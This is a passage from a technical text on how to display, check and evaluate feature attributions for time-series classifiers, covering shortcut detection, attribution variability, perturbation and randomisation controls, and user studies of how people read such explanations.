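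People who examine attributions often suspect an error in the model. A classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as a mark that appears in many images of one class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a way to search a dataset for shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The method computes attributions for many images, sums them within the cells of a coarser grid, and clusters the results, with t-SNE maps to display the groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added scores for how well the clusters separate, to rank the most suspicious classes.

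The same search should work for time series if the shortcut always occurs at the same time step, for example if all recordings from one hospital start with a calibration pulse. If the pulse can occur at any step, the affected samples will be scattered under ordinary distance measures. A cluster is only a reason to suspect a shortcut, because there may be a legitimate reason for the model to treat that group differently.

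Sometimes a cluster reflects wrong labels. Wagner and colleagues clustered the attributions for one type of heart attack, which affects the front of the heart and the wall between its chambers. In one of the two clusters from their shallow network, a small R-peak remained in the leads where a severe heart attack would have removed it. Women made up 69% of this cluster, compared with 53% of all ECGs with the label. The network gave the ECGs in this cluster an average probability of 0.41 of being normal, compared with 0.09 for all ECGs with the label. They examined ten of the women's ECGs and concluded that modern standards would class them as normal variants.

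They discovered this by going back to the signals, because a projection can't show when in the series the evidence lies. Shuffling the time steps in the same way for every sample would leave all the Euclidean distances, and therefore the map, unchanged. Boubekki and colleagues keep the timing visible by clustering time steps instead of samples. In their displays, the confident clusters for heart attacks lie mostly around the QRS complex and the early ST segment, while the clusters for conduction disorders are fragmented and uncertain around the QRS complex.

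## Showing how reliable the attributions are

A figure can avoid every drawing problem described so far and still mislead, because the attributions may not reflect what the model used. A tidy display is weak evidence that they do. Grad-CAM, for example, calculates scores in a late layer of the network, where there are fewer positions than in the input, and interpolates between them, so its heatmaps look smooth whatever the network has learned. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highlights matched the labelled parts of recordings from an electric screwdriver almost perfectly, but they warn that such highlights can look good without reflecting how the model behaves.

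Evidence of faithfulness has to come from further calculations, and the results often fit in a small panel next to the plot.

### Three sources of variation

An analyst who explains the same prediction twice may get different attributions for three reasons, each with a different meaning.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random seed | Model, input and method | The estimate is imprecise |
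| The attribution method | Model and input | The methods measure different things, or at least one is inaccurate |
| The seed used in training | Data, type of network and method | The networks may use different evidence |

SHAP values vary between runs because software usually estimates them from random samples. *GRAIL* (2026), a related method that scores regions of a time series, had an error of about 14% of the average absolute attribution when it used 128 random orders of the regions. In the running example, an error of 14% would be about 0.016, which is too large to tell whether the attributions at steps 2 and 10 are positive or negative. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

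In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on tabular data with five different samples of 100 background rows, which supply values for the features treated as unknown. For one confident loan refusal by a model, two runs had no features in common among their top three. Measures of overall distance can miss such changes. In the running example, swapping the attributions at steps 5 and 7 moves the whole vector by only 0.03 but changes which step ranks first.

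Consistent results can also be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with cluster averages, the runs became more alike, but the attributions could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline uses no random numbers, so any errors are identical in every run.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed while keeping the SHAP settings fixed, to isolate the effect of retraining. Retraining generally changed the attributions more than rerunning SHAP did on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, but less on the two with about 45,000. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made a similar comparison for networks trained on sequences of students' activity in online courses. For each course, five networks trained with different seeds performed equally well, but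 their importance scores varied much more than those from five reruns of the explanation method on one network.

Differences between the attributions of retrained networks aren't necessarily errors, since each set may be right about its own network. They also don't prove that the networks work differently, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. A figure that explains one deployed network can leave the others out. But if an author claims that a certain part of the heartbeat is useful for diagnosing a disease, the figure should show attributions from several networks, because one network may have found only one of several usable signs.

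### When methods disagree about the sign

Suppose three methods assign attributions of 0.40, 0.10 and −0.05 to the same time step. The mean is 0.15, so a plot of the mean would show that the step moderately raised the output. None of the methods gave that result, and one indicates that the step lowered the output. The mean also depends on the choice of methods. Adding a close variant of the first method that also returns 0.40 would raise the mean to 0.21 with hardly any new evidence. A confidence interval would be misleading too, because the methods are not repeated measurements of one quantity.

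The analyst needs to put the three values in comparable units before plotting them together. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing values in the same way. Outputs often differ because some software explains the probability and some explains the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the running example, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and the log-odds rise from −1.39 to 1.39, so additive attributions sum to 0.60 for the probability and 2.77 for the log-odds. No constant factor converts one set into the other, so the analyst has to recalculate the attributions for a shared output. The analyst also needs to multiply a plain gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline.

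Small multiples give each method its own panel below the signal, with the same time axis, zero line and limits. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) used a similar layout for a network that predicted students' success in online courses, with one heatmap per method. Two counterfactual methods produced quite different heatmaps, one of which looked more like SHAP's heatmap than like the other. The colours followed a log scale, which can't represent negative numbers, so these heatmaps couldn't have shown a disagreement about sign.

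If there is no room for several panels, a vertical bar at each step can run from the lowest attribution to the highest, with a differently shaped mark for each method. In the example, the bar would run from −0.05 to 0.40, crossing zero, which shows that the sign is uncertain.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that attribution methods can agree closely and still all be wrong. For example, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same misleading row of bumps for the model that measured a rhythm's power.

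### Altering the input

A perturbation test checks attributions against the model's behaviour. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used this version:

1. Rank the time steps by attribution.
2. Replace the measurements at the top 2% of steps, run the model, and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
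3. Continue in increments of 2% until half the series has changed.
4. Go back to the original series and repeat the process, starting with the lowest-ranked steps.
5. At each stage, subtract the probability from the first run from the one in the second, and average the differences.

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if changing the top-ranked steps did more damage than changing the lowest-ranked ones, and negative if it did less.

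The ranking has to account for the signs of the attributions. In the running example, ranking by absolute size puts step 6 third, but its measurement lowered the output, so replacing it should raise the probability. A test that scores attributions by how far the probability falls would penalize a correct attribution here.

Choosing the replacement value is harder, because time series have no obvious value that means "no information". A flat line at zero on an ECG could be a normal pause between beats or a detached electrode. Baer and colleagues tried several common replacements, all of which can fail.

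| Replacement | A way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Zero | Changes nothing where the signal is already zero |
| Average of the current and preceding steps | Removes a spike but barely changes a long-lasting level |
| The same value with its sign flipped | Turns a peak into an equally striking dip |
| Random noise | Adds sudden jumps that the model may react to |

Replacements can also create series unlike any in the training data, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that this makes the test unreliable. *GRAIL* partly avoids this problem by using a generative model to fill in plausible values. It outperformed twelve other methods in a test with such replacements, but it probably had an advantage because it also uses them to compute its attributions.

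The choice of replacement values can reverse the result of an evaluation. For a single network trained on Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing, Baer and colleagues gave occlusion a score of 0.33 when they replaced values with local averages and −0.16 when they replaced them with noise.

### No best method, and results that depend on the class

Benchmarks have not settled which attribution method to use. In the 2025 version of *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods on six datasets with five metrics, and no method was consistently best. The reason may be that different methods do well on different tests. In an earlier version of the paper, Grad-CAM did well when the test altered separate time steps, but comparatively badly when it altered longer stretches. Integrated gradients responded strongly to changes in the network's weights, but its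 faithfulness was below average when the test altered separate steps.

A figure that reports a score for attributions should also give the score for random attributions. In one case, random attributions scored 0.57 for faithfulness, so a score of 0.6 on that test would be barely better than chance.

A good average score may come entirely from one class. Baer and colleagues tested occlusion on the FordA engine recordings, with zero as the replacement value, and its average score for one network was 0.205. They also calculated a class-adjusted score by subtracting half the difference between the two classes' averages from the overall average. If the classes are equally large, this equals the lower of the two averages. Here it was −0.001, so one class scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

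Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. Suppose a network classifies an engine as faulty if it detects a certain vibration and as healthy otherwise. Replacing measurements with zeros can remove the vibration and change the prediction from "faulty" to "healthy", but it won't change "healthy" to "faulty". Attributions for healthy engines would then fail the test even if they were correct. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class and trying replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

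A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), tested three attribution methods on synthetic data in which the location of the evidence was known. Each series consisted of 150 steps of noise plus one pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. The pattern had the same basic shape in both classes but was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1. Combining the four patterns with these two differences gave eight datasets.

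The attributions matched the pattern's location better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the perturbation test gave better scores for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two measures was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29.

The perturbation test may not be at fault. The known location shows where the researchers put the pattern, but the network may have used only part of it. For instance, a network could recognise a level shift by its edges, and attributions confined to the edges would then be faithful even though they missed most of the pattern. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a high perturbation score as proof that the classes differ at the highlighted steps.

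### The same display for a random model

One useful control is to repeat the random-weights test by Adebayo and colleagues on the input in the figure and show the result next to the original. The weights contain what the network learned, so if an attribution method is useful for debugging, its output should change when the weights are randomized. If the two displays look alike, the original pattern probably comes from the input, the network's structure or the attribution method, so it is poor evidence of what the network learned.

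The random model's display needs its own scale. The model's output may hardly change between the baseline and the input, in which case its attributions would be tiny. On a shared scale, its display would look blank and the original would seem to pass the check, even if both had the same shape.

A single random model's attributions might also differ from the trained model's by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, uses five sets of random weights and shows the attributions that correlate most strongly with the trained model's, which is the comparison least favourable to the trained model.

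*GNN-VIEW* also compares the attributions with the input, which catches a problem the random model can miss. The attribution curve for the model that added up its inputs with equal weights copies the signal. Giving each input a different random weight would scramble that curve, so the original curve would differ from the random model's and pass the control.

Cosine similarity is often high for unsigned attributions, so it can miss differences between two displays. Two curves that alternate between 0.9 and 1.1 in opposite phase have a similarity of 0.98, although one peaks wherever the other dips. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of image models, the versions of one kind of map from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top 10% of positions overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give.

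Passing this control doesn't show that attributions are faithful. Pure noise would pass, since it looks different every time, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the test for rewarding noisy explanations. The paper also shows that randomising only the top layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so even a good method may produce similar displays before and after randomisation. Randomising all the weights at once, as *GNN-VIEW* does, avoids that problem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result also depends on the data and the task, so running the control on the model in the figure is safer than citing a pass from another study.

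### Top steps against random steps

A second control compares altering the top-ranked steps with altering the same number of random steps. Suppose that in the running example, setting a measurement to its baseline value subtracts exactly its attribution from the output. Altering steps 5 and 7 then lowers the output by 0.78, from 0.80 to 0.02, while altering two random steps lowers it by 0.10 on average. Of the 66 possible pairs, the next most influential lowers it by 0.49. A caption could give all three decreases.

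This control can rule out the possibility that altering any two steps would have had the same effect. LIME would have failed this control on the ResNet-based networks in Schlegel and colleagues' 2019 test, where it did worse than chance. The control can't show that the replacement value was neutral, so it is worth repeating with a second replacement value.

The random steps should also be arranged like the top ones. If the top ten steps are consecutive, replacing ten scattered steps breaks the signal in more places and may change the model's output more for that reason. A randomly placed block of ten is a fairer comparison.

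In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) ran this kind of control on a network that forecasts grocery sales. Masking inputs in order of attribution changed the forecast faster than masking them in random order, with an average gap of 0.22 over 30 randomly chosen series. Revealing inputs in order of attribution, starting from a baseline, also recovered the original forecast faster than revealing them in random order, with a gap of 0.27. Both results were statistically significant and held when Kechyn repeated the tests with five random seeds.

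The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for masking and 0.44 for revealing. If they were normally distributed, the attributions would do worse than random order for about 18% of series in the masking test and 27% in the revealing test. Kechyn therefore presents the result as evidence about the method across many series, not about each one. A figure that explains a single forecast should print the control for that forecast, because a good average doesn't show that its attributions beat random order.

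## What readers learn from these displays

Even when an attribution passes all these controls, readers may learn nothing about the model from it. They have to connect the plot to the signal, guess what the model responds to, and apply that guess to the next case. Forward simulation, the prediction task from *CoAX*, measures whether readers can do this.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test how accurate a highlight must be for people to learn from it. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them series of 200 time steps, each drawn as a line with a heatmap over it. Each series was a random walk with a 30-step bump added at a random place. The supposed AI answered "Class A" if the bump was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. There was no real model, so the researchers knew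 exactly which time steps determined each answer. The random walk also had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the highlight to find the bump.

For one group, the highlight covered the bump exactly, apart from some noise that made it look like real attributions. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump. Everyone practised on 20 series, with the AI's answer shown after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

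| Overlap with the bump | People | Average correct | Named the rule afterwards | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 9 |

People did significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with exact highlights. The 70% and 55% groups did not differ meaningfully, probably because both were close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. The estimated loss at 85% was 6.6 percentage points, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore doesn't show whether a small improvement in faithfulness, of the kind that raises benchmark scores, makes any difference to readers.

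A highlight could be 70% right and still almost useless, probably because of the shape of the bump. A highlight that sits nine steps too far to the right of a peak misses most of the climb and covers the whole descent, so it appears to mark a falling stretch. One that sits too far to the left appears to mark a rising stretch. For valleys, the reverse is true. Because the researchers chose the direction at random, rising and falling highlights were equally common in both classes, and anyone who decided that the AI was detecting falls would be right half the time. In the 70% group, 37 of 50 people named a wrong feature, such as a trend, as did 33 of 48 in the 55% group.

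Every group saw some kind of highlight, so the study doesn't show whether poorly placed highlights misled people or merely failed to help them. People who saw only the line might have done just as well.

### Correct highlights that half the readers couldn't use

Hardly any of the 51 people in the exact-highlights group scored near its average of 69%. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test series right, which only about one in 170 people would do by guessing. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. If those 28 averaged exactly 50%, the 23 must have averaged about 92%.

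With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Misplacing the highlight therefore mostly stopped people who would otherwise have worked out the rule from doing so, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Those who did work it out seem to have done so early, because the average for exact highlights rose above chance by the seventh practice trial and stayed there. The averages for the other groups never clearly did so during practice.

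People who predicted well also did not always know the rule. Of the 23 successful people, 12 said afterwards that the AI used peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Conversely, with 85% overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them got 16 or more right.

Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, described only the heatmap. Some said the AI "focused on the hot areas", which is true of any heatmap and doesn't help with the next prediction. These people may have taken the colour for the explanation itself, when it only marked the part of the line they needed to examine.

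People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With exact highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people shown highlights with 70% overlap and 37% of those shown 55% overlap, although both groups did little better than chance. Ratings of the explanation correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the exact group (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). In the other groups, the correlation was mostly close to zero. Even in the exact group, ratings did not predict accuracy among people who scored below 80%. Asking readers whether they understand a display will therefore tend to miss the ones who don't.

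### A location is not a rule

Even an exact highlight showed people only where to look. They still had to work out that direction mattered, and not height, width, steepness or position in the series. One highlighted series can't show which of these properties a model uses. For example, suppose model A returns the measurement at step 5, and model B returns the rise from step 4 to step 5. The table gives their outputs for two inputs, with the gradient-times-input attributions for steps 4 and 5 in parentheses.

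| Measurements at steps 4 and 5 | Model A: x[5] | Model B: x[5] − x[4] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 2 (0 and 2) | 2 (0 and 2) |
| 2 and 2 | 2 (0 and 2) | 0 (−2 and 2) |

The two models have the same output and attributions for the first input, so their heatmaps are identical. A reader who has seen only that heatmap can't know whether the output for the second input will be 2 or 0. The second heatmap would help a reader tell the models apart, but only if the reader already suspects that the rise might matter. Several examples are more useful than one, and the most useful are those for which the plausible rules give different outputs.

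Signed attributions would have let people complete Baer and colleagues' task without looking at the line. If the heatmaps had shown evidence for Class A in red and evidence against it in blue, every peak would have been red and every valley blue, and people could have scored 100% by naming the colour. Students in *CoAX* used a similar shortcut with the bars, adding up the two colours. Unsigned highlights are a stricter test of what people learn about the model, although they leave out information that a reader would want in practice.

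The rule in this study was also very simple, with a single bump in a single channel. Real models may combine several parts of a signal, and real attributions have errors other than a sideways shift. On the other hand, the participants had no expertise to draw on and the axes had no labels, whereas a cardiologist who sees a highlight on a P wave already knows several things that might be wrong with it.

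### What people prefer

Asking people which explanation they like is much easier. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 online participants to compare explanations for images, text, audio and ECGs. In each trial, participants saw an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the explanation they thought was better.

The ECG displays were three kinds of heatmap and one set of examples. Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and saliency maps coloured the background behind the signal, while SHAP highlighted slices that counted for or against the prediction. The examples were the training heartbeats whose activations in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to the input's.

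| ECG explanation | Chosen when offered |
|---|---|
| Similar heartbeats | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.0% |
| Saliency map | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 32.8% |

These rates depend on which methods were compared. Each method faced the other three equally often, so a heatmap that lost to the examples about 85% of the time and won half its trials against the other heatmaps would win about 38% overall. People strongly preferred the examples, but these rates aren't evidence that they disliked heatmaps.

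Schlegel and Keim cite this study as clear evidence that examples are "better suited" to time series than heatmaps. But Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against calling any of the methods inherently superior, and say only which ones appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning.

The weaker reading is right, because the question had no correct answer. The researchers doubted that the average participant could interpret an ECG, so their attention checks for this part gave people the true label and asked only whether the model was right. Someone who can't read an ECG has little basis for judging whether a highlight is in a sensible place, but can still see that two heartbeats look alike.

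That resemblance may also persuade readers more than it should. The matching heartbeats often shared the input's shape, noise and position in the window, so a reader can't tell which of these similarities the network relied on. From an example display, the reader has to infer both which part of the series mattered and what rule the network applied. The display also shows other people's data, which raises privacy concerns if the data are medical records.

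The result was the opposite for text. People chose examples in only 43.7% of the comparisons that included them, but chose LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of theirs. The nearest training sentences often seemed unrelated to the input, and highlighted words are easy for any reader to interpret. So the preference for examples doesn't hold for all sequences, and seems to depend on how good the examples are and whether people can make sense of the highlighted part.

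Ratings may also fail to distinguish between attribution methods. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared LIME and SHAP explanations of a forecasting model and found that participants understood them almost equally well, with LIME very slightly ahead. Yet in Schlegel and colleagues' 2019 perturbation test, SHAP did far better than LIME for one type of network. The two studies used different models and data, but the contrast illustrates that an explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful.

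### Does expertise explain the difference?

Medical professionals seem to like heatmaps better than the general public does. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) sent professionals a survey with two mock displays. One coloured the ECG red where it contributed strongly to the predicted arrhythmia and green where it mattered little. The other showed three signals: the measured ECG, a counterfactual version changed just enough for the model to classify it as normal, and the average signal for the predicted arrhythmia. All five respondents preferred the heatmap because it clearly showed which parts of the ECG mattered most.

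Expertise is a plausible reason. A cardiologist can turn a location into a medical question, such as whether the QRS complex is too wide, and may not need a picture of a normal heartbeat for comparison. A layperson can't do that, so comparing whole heartbeats is more useful to them.

But the two studies don't show this, because they offered different choices. The lay participants chose between heatmaps and similar examples, and the professionals between a heatmap and a counterfactual. The professionals may also have preferred one coloured line to three lines for reasons unrelated to counterfactuals. Even if the five professionals were a random sample, their unanimous vote would allow 95% confidence only that at least 55% of such professionals share the preference.

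The survey also used clean mock-ups, and people who liked them may feel differently about the output of an actual method. Beck and John later computed heatmaps with four versions of SHAP. Two versions produced abrupt changes of colour that could confuse users. The other two produced smoother heatmaps, but these were not consistent between heartbeats with the same arrhythmia. For premature ventricular contractions, both highlighted a trough that doctors don't use for the diagnosis.

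*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2025) presents a version of LIME for series with one channel and a study in which 160 people, divided into a treatment group and a control group, predicted how a forecasting model's output would change. The explanations were significantly more effective for people without a background in computer science, perhaps because those with one already had a fair idea of how a forecaster behaves and so had less to gain. This result concerns technical knowledge, and it doesn't show how knowledge of the signals themselves would change what people learn.

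### Counterfactuals first, attributions on demand

Schlegel and Keim propose combining attributions with counterfactuals. Their plan follows a well-known rule for interactive graphics: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. The reader starts with the original series next to one or more counterfactuals, turns to the attributions for a closer look, and finally edits single time steps to see how the prediction changes. They argue that counterfactuals fit how people naturally reason about decisions. For readers without expertise, they would use counterfactuals instead of attributions.

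In principle, a counterfactual gives a reader more information than a highlight does, because it shows the direction and size of a change that would alter the prediction. For example, it might show that the prediction would have changed if the measurement at step 5 had been 0.9 instead of 2. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed series, whereas no single run can confirm an attribution.

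But one counterfactual shows only one way to change the model's output. Suppose a model raises an alarm when the measurements at steps 5 and 7 add up to more than 3, and both are 2. Lowering either measurement to 0.9 stops the alarm. A reader who sees only the counterfactual that changes step 5 will probably conclude that step 7 didn't matter. An additive attribution method with a zero baseline, applied to the sum that the model compares with 3, would give both steps the same value. Each display can miss something the other shows, which is a good argument for showing both.

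Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, tested part of this idea with 65 informatics students and researchers. They used three datasets, in which each series covers 24 hours:

- Power demand in Italian households, in winter or summer.
- Pedestrians on a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown, on weekdays or at weekends.
- Power demand at a charging station for electric cars, on weekdays or at weekends.

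One group saw six prototypes, three typical real series from each class. A second group also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, drawn as a dotted line wherever it differed from the original. A third group could also edit the series and watch the predicted class, the model's confidence and the counterfactual change. Everyone then predicted which class the model would assign to each of ten new series per dataset, without the prototypes in view.

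| Shown in training | Power demand | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |
| All groups | 62.7% | 79.0% | 58.4% | 66.7% |

Overall accuracy was 66.7%, which is better than guessing, but adding counterfactuals or editing didn't help. The group with only prototypes scored highest overall. The paper reports no significance test for these differences, and each group had only about 16 to 24 people, so the order may be due to chance. Still, a large benefit from counterfactuals or editing would probably have been visible.

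Håvardstun and colleagues suggest several reasons. People without expertise may be unable to use the additional information. Someone with a rough rule that works for, say, 80% of series may also find exceptions while editing, abandon the rule and do worse. All three groups also spent about 16 minutes in total, although the third had far more to explore. People most often mentioned a rule for the pedestrian data, where a sharp dip at the start meant one class and no dip meant the other. Results were also best on this dataset, which suggests that people do well when the examples allow a rule that fits in one sentence.

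The test may also have favoured prototypes, because all the test series were real and knowing what is typical of each class helps a lot with typical cases. Counterfactuals lie close to the boundary between the classes and are partly artificial, so they might have been more useful for predicting borderline series. The car-charging model was also a poor subject, because there may have been no simple rule to find. It was right only 57% of the time, whereas always answering "weekday" would have been right about 74% of the time.

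None of the groups saw attributions, so the full proposal remains untested. The counterfactuals themselves depended on attributions, however. Native Guide, the method that produced them, starts from a similar real series of the other class and uses class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to decide which stretch to change. If the map highlights the wrong stretch, the counterfactual may still flip the prediction, but with a larger or stranger change than necessary.

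### Sleep scorers at work

Professionals who use an explanation at work have skills that online participants lack, and their mistakes have consequences for them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professional sleep scorers who marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings with dozens of channels, including brain activity, breathing and pulse. A network suggested where arousals might begin.

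With the opaque version of the system, scorers saw only the suggestions. With the transparent version, they could also open a 60-second plot of the ten most relevant channels for each suggestion. Coloured points on the signals marked the time steps with positive attributions above a threshold, and darker green meant higher attribution. Scorers could choose among three thresholds. Six of the eight preferred the medium level of detail, and two preferred the most detailed.

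But attributions were only one of six additions. The transparent version also showed:

- the network's confidence at every time step, as an extra channel
- the confidence threshold for making a suggestion
- a line at the most likely start of the arousal
- the highest confidence for each suggestion
- a bar chart of how much each channel mattered overall.

Any benefit could therefore have come from the confidence values alone. Scorers rated the confidence channel slightly more helpful than the attribution plots (8.5 versus 8.4 out of 10), and one said they missed having the threshold and confidence when using the opaque version.

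In the paper's main result, transparency improved scorers' performance by about 30% when they used the AI to review their own earlier work. Kraft and colleagues measured performance by dividing each scorer's F1 score by the AI's F1 score on the same recording. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a scorer finds more of the real events and marks fewer false ones.

| AI help | Version | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio |
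|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a first manual pass | Opaque | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| After a first manual pass | Transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start | Opaque | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Much of the 30% comes from dividing by the AI's own F1. Each condition used a different patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers, and the AI happened to do worse on the two recordings with the transparent version. If the scorers had reached the same F1 on the two recordings where help came after a manual pass, the ratio would still have been 14% higher for the transparent version. Their actual F1 was 13% higher with that version (0.59 against 0.52). When help came from the start, their F1 was lower with the transparent version (0.54 against 0.58). With one recording per condition, the effect of transparency can't be separated from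 how hard each recording was to score.

The choice of reference also matters. These scores measure agreement with the clinical annotations that the network learned from. By that standard, AI help raised the scorers' average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the scorers' own unaided work and the clinical annotations. Measured against this consensus, the average was 0.57 both with and without AI. The suggestions seem to have moved people towards the standard in the training data, which isn't necessarily the same as making them more accurate. (The consensus has a bias of its own, since it includes the scorers' earlier answers.)

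The scorers nevertheless rated the transparent version higher than the opaque one, both for usefulness (9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4) and for trust (8.8, compared with 7.3). All eight said that the explanations were completely understandable and helped them check suggestions. But in the review phases they mostly added marks and seldom removed their own, and they added more with the transparent version. On average, they couldn't tell the AI's correct suggestions from its false ones, as judged by the consensus.

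One scorer's confidence in the AI did not match the results. This scorer said the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly, and accepted most of its suggestions when reviewing the recordings. Measured against the consensus, this scorer missed fewer arousals than anyone else after the review but marked many more false ones. Another scorer thought the transparent version made the work much faster. It did when help came from the start, but in the review phase this person took about twice as long with it. For the whole group, the transparent version raised the median time from 38 to 66 minutes for review and from 18 to 36 minutes when help came from the start.

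Six of the scorers could name signals that tended to trigger a suggestion from the network, such as a faster pulse or leg movements. One noticed that the network used very different data from what a human scorer usually watches. The bar chart ranked two breathing sensors and the pulse highest, while guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain signal. One scorer suggested giving the brain signal more weight in the network.

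It isn't clear whether this reflects the network or the attribution method. Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the baseline and acknowledge that it may have introduced artefacts in some channels. They saw any unfaithful explanations as a chance to test whether scorers would notice them. The scorers rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10, but without a check on which explanations were faithful, the high rating could mean that the explanations were faithful or that the scorers missed the unfaithful ones.

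In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of transformer models, a type of neural network, with 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites. The operators compared explanations, predicted the model's output and rated their satisfaction. The researchers concluded that the three measures together gave a fuller picture of whether an explanation was good and relevant to the operators. This fits the other results in this section, where how much people liked an explanation often didn't match how well they could use it.

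### Would a written explanation help?

A few sentences beside a chart might help many people who misread it, and language models can now write these sentences. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this in August 2026 with 128 online participants. Each person saw seven explanation charts twice, once without text and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts included SHAP plots, highlighted words and a heatmap on a photograph of a circuit board, but no time series.

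With the text, people's agreement that they understood the model rose by 0.35 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction rose by 0.26. Ratings rose most among those with the least experience of such charts. But nobody had to predict an output or find an error. In the study with the misplaced highlights, more than a third of people felt they understood an AI whose outputs they could barely predict.

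The texts also contained information that wasn't in the charts. The one for the circuit board mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't make the heatmap clearer. The same text usefully warned that the heatmap showed where the model had detected an anomaly, not why it had occurred. That warning would suit most attribution plots. For a time series, a written rule could supply what a highlight lacks, but only if someone has checked the rule against the model. A language model that sees only the picture has to guess the rule from the highlight, as Baer and colleagues' participants did.

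### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same attributions as a curve and as a heatmap. The studies above compared heatmaps with examples or counterfactuals, varied how accurate a highlight was, or changed several parts of a display at once. General research on charts suggests that a curve should be better for reading single values and colour for judging averages, but nobody appears to have tested whether this holds for attributions, or whether it affects what people learn about a model.

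An experiment to fill this gap could work as follows:

1. Write a model with a known rule, such as a comparison between two parts of the signal, and compute signed, additive attributions for it. Check them against the rule, so that every question has a correct answer.
2. Assign each person at random to one display: a curve in a panel below the signal, a coloured background, bars, or the signal alone. Use the same numbers, panel width and limits for the axis and the colour scale.
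3. Ask people to read the display. Which time step has the largest attribution? Did a given measurement raise or lower the output? Which of two heartbeats contributed more in total?
4. Have them click on the measurement that a peak refers to, and record how many time steps they are off.
5. Let them practise predicting the output with feedback, then test them on new series, half with the attributions and half without.
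6. Ask them to state the rule and to edit a series so that the prediction changes. The model itself can check the edit.
7. Record their confidence in every answer.

The attributions should explain whichever class the model predicted, because if they always explained the same class, people could often tell the prediction from the dominant colour or from which side of zero the curve was on, as with the coloured bars. Each person should see only one display, because people can learn from the first display how to read the next, as may have happened with the force plots in Collaris and colleagues' study.

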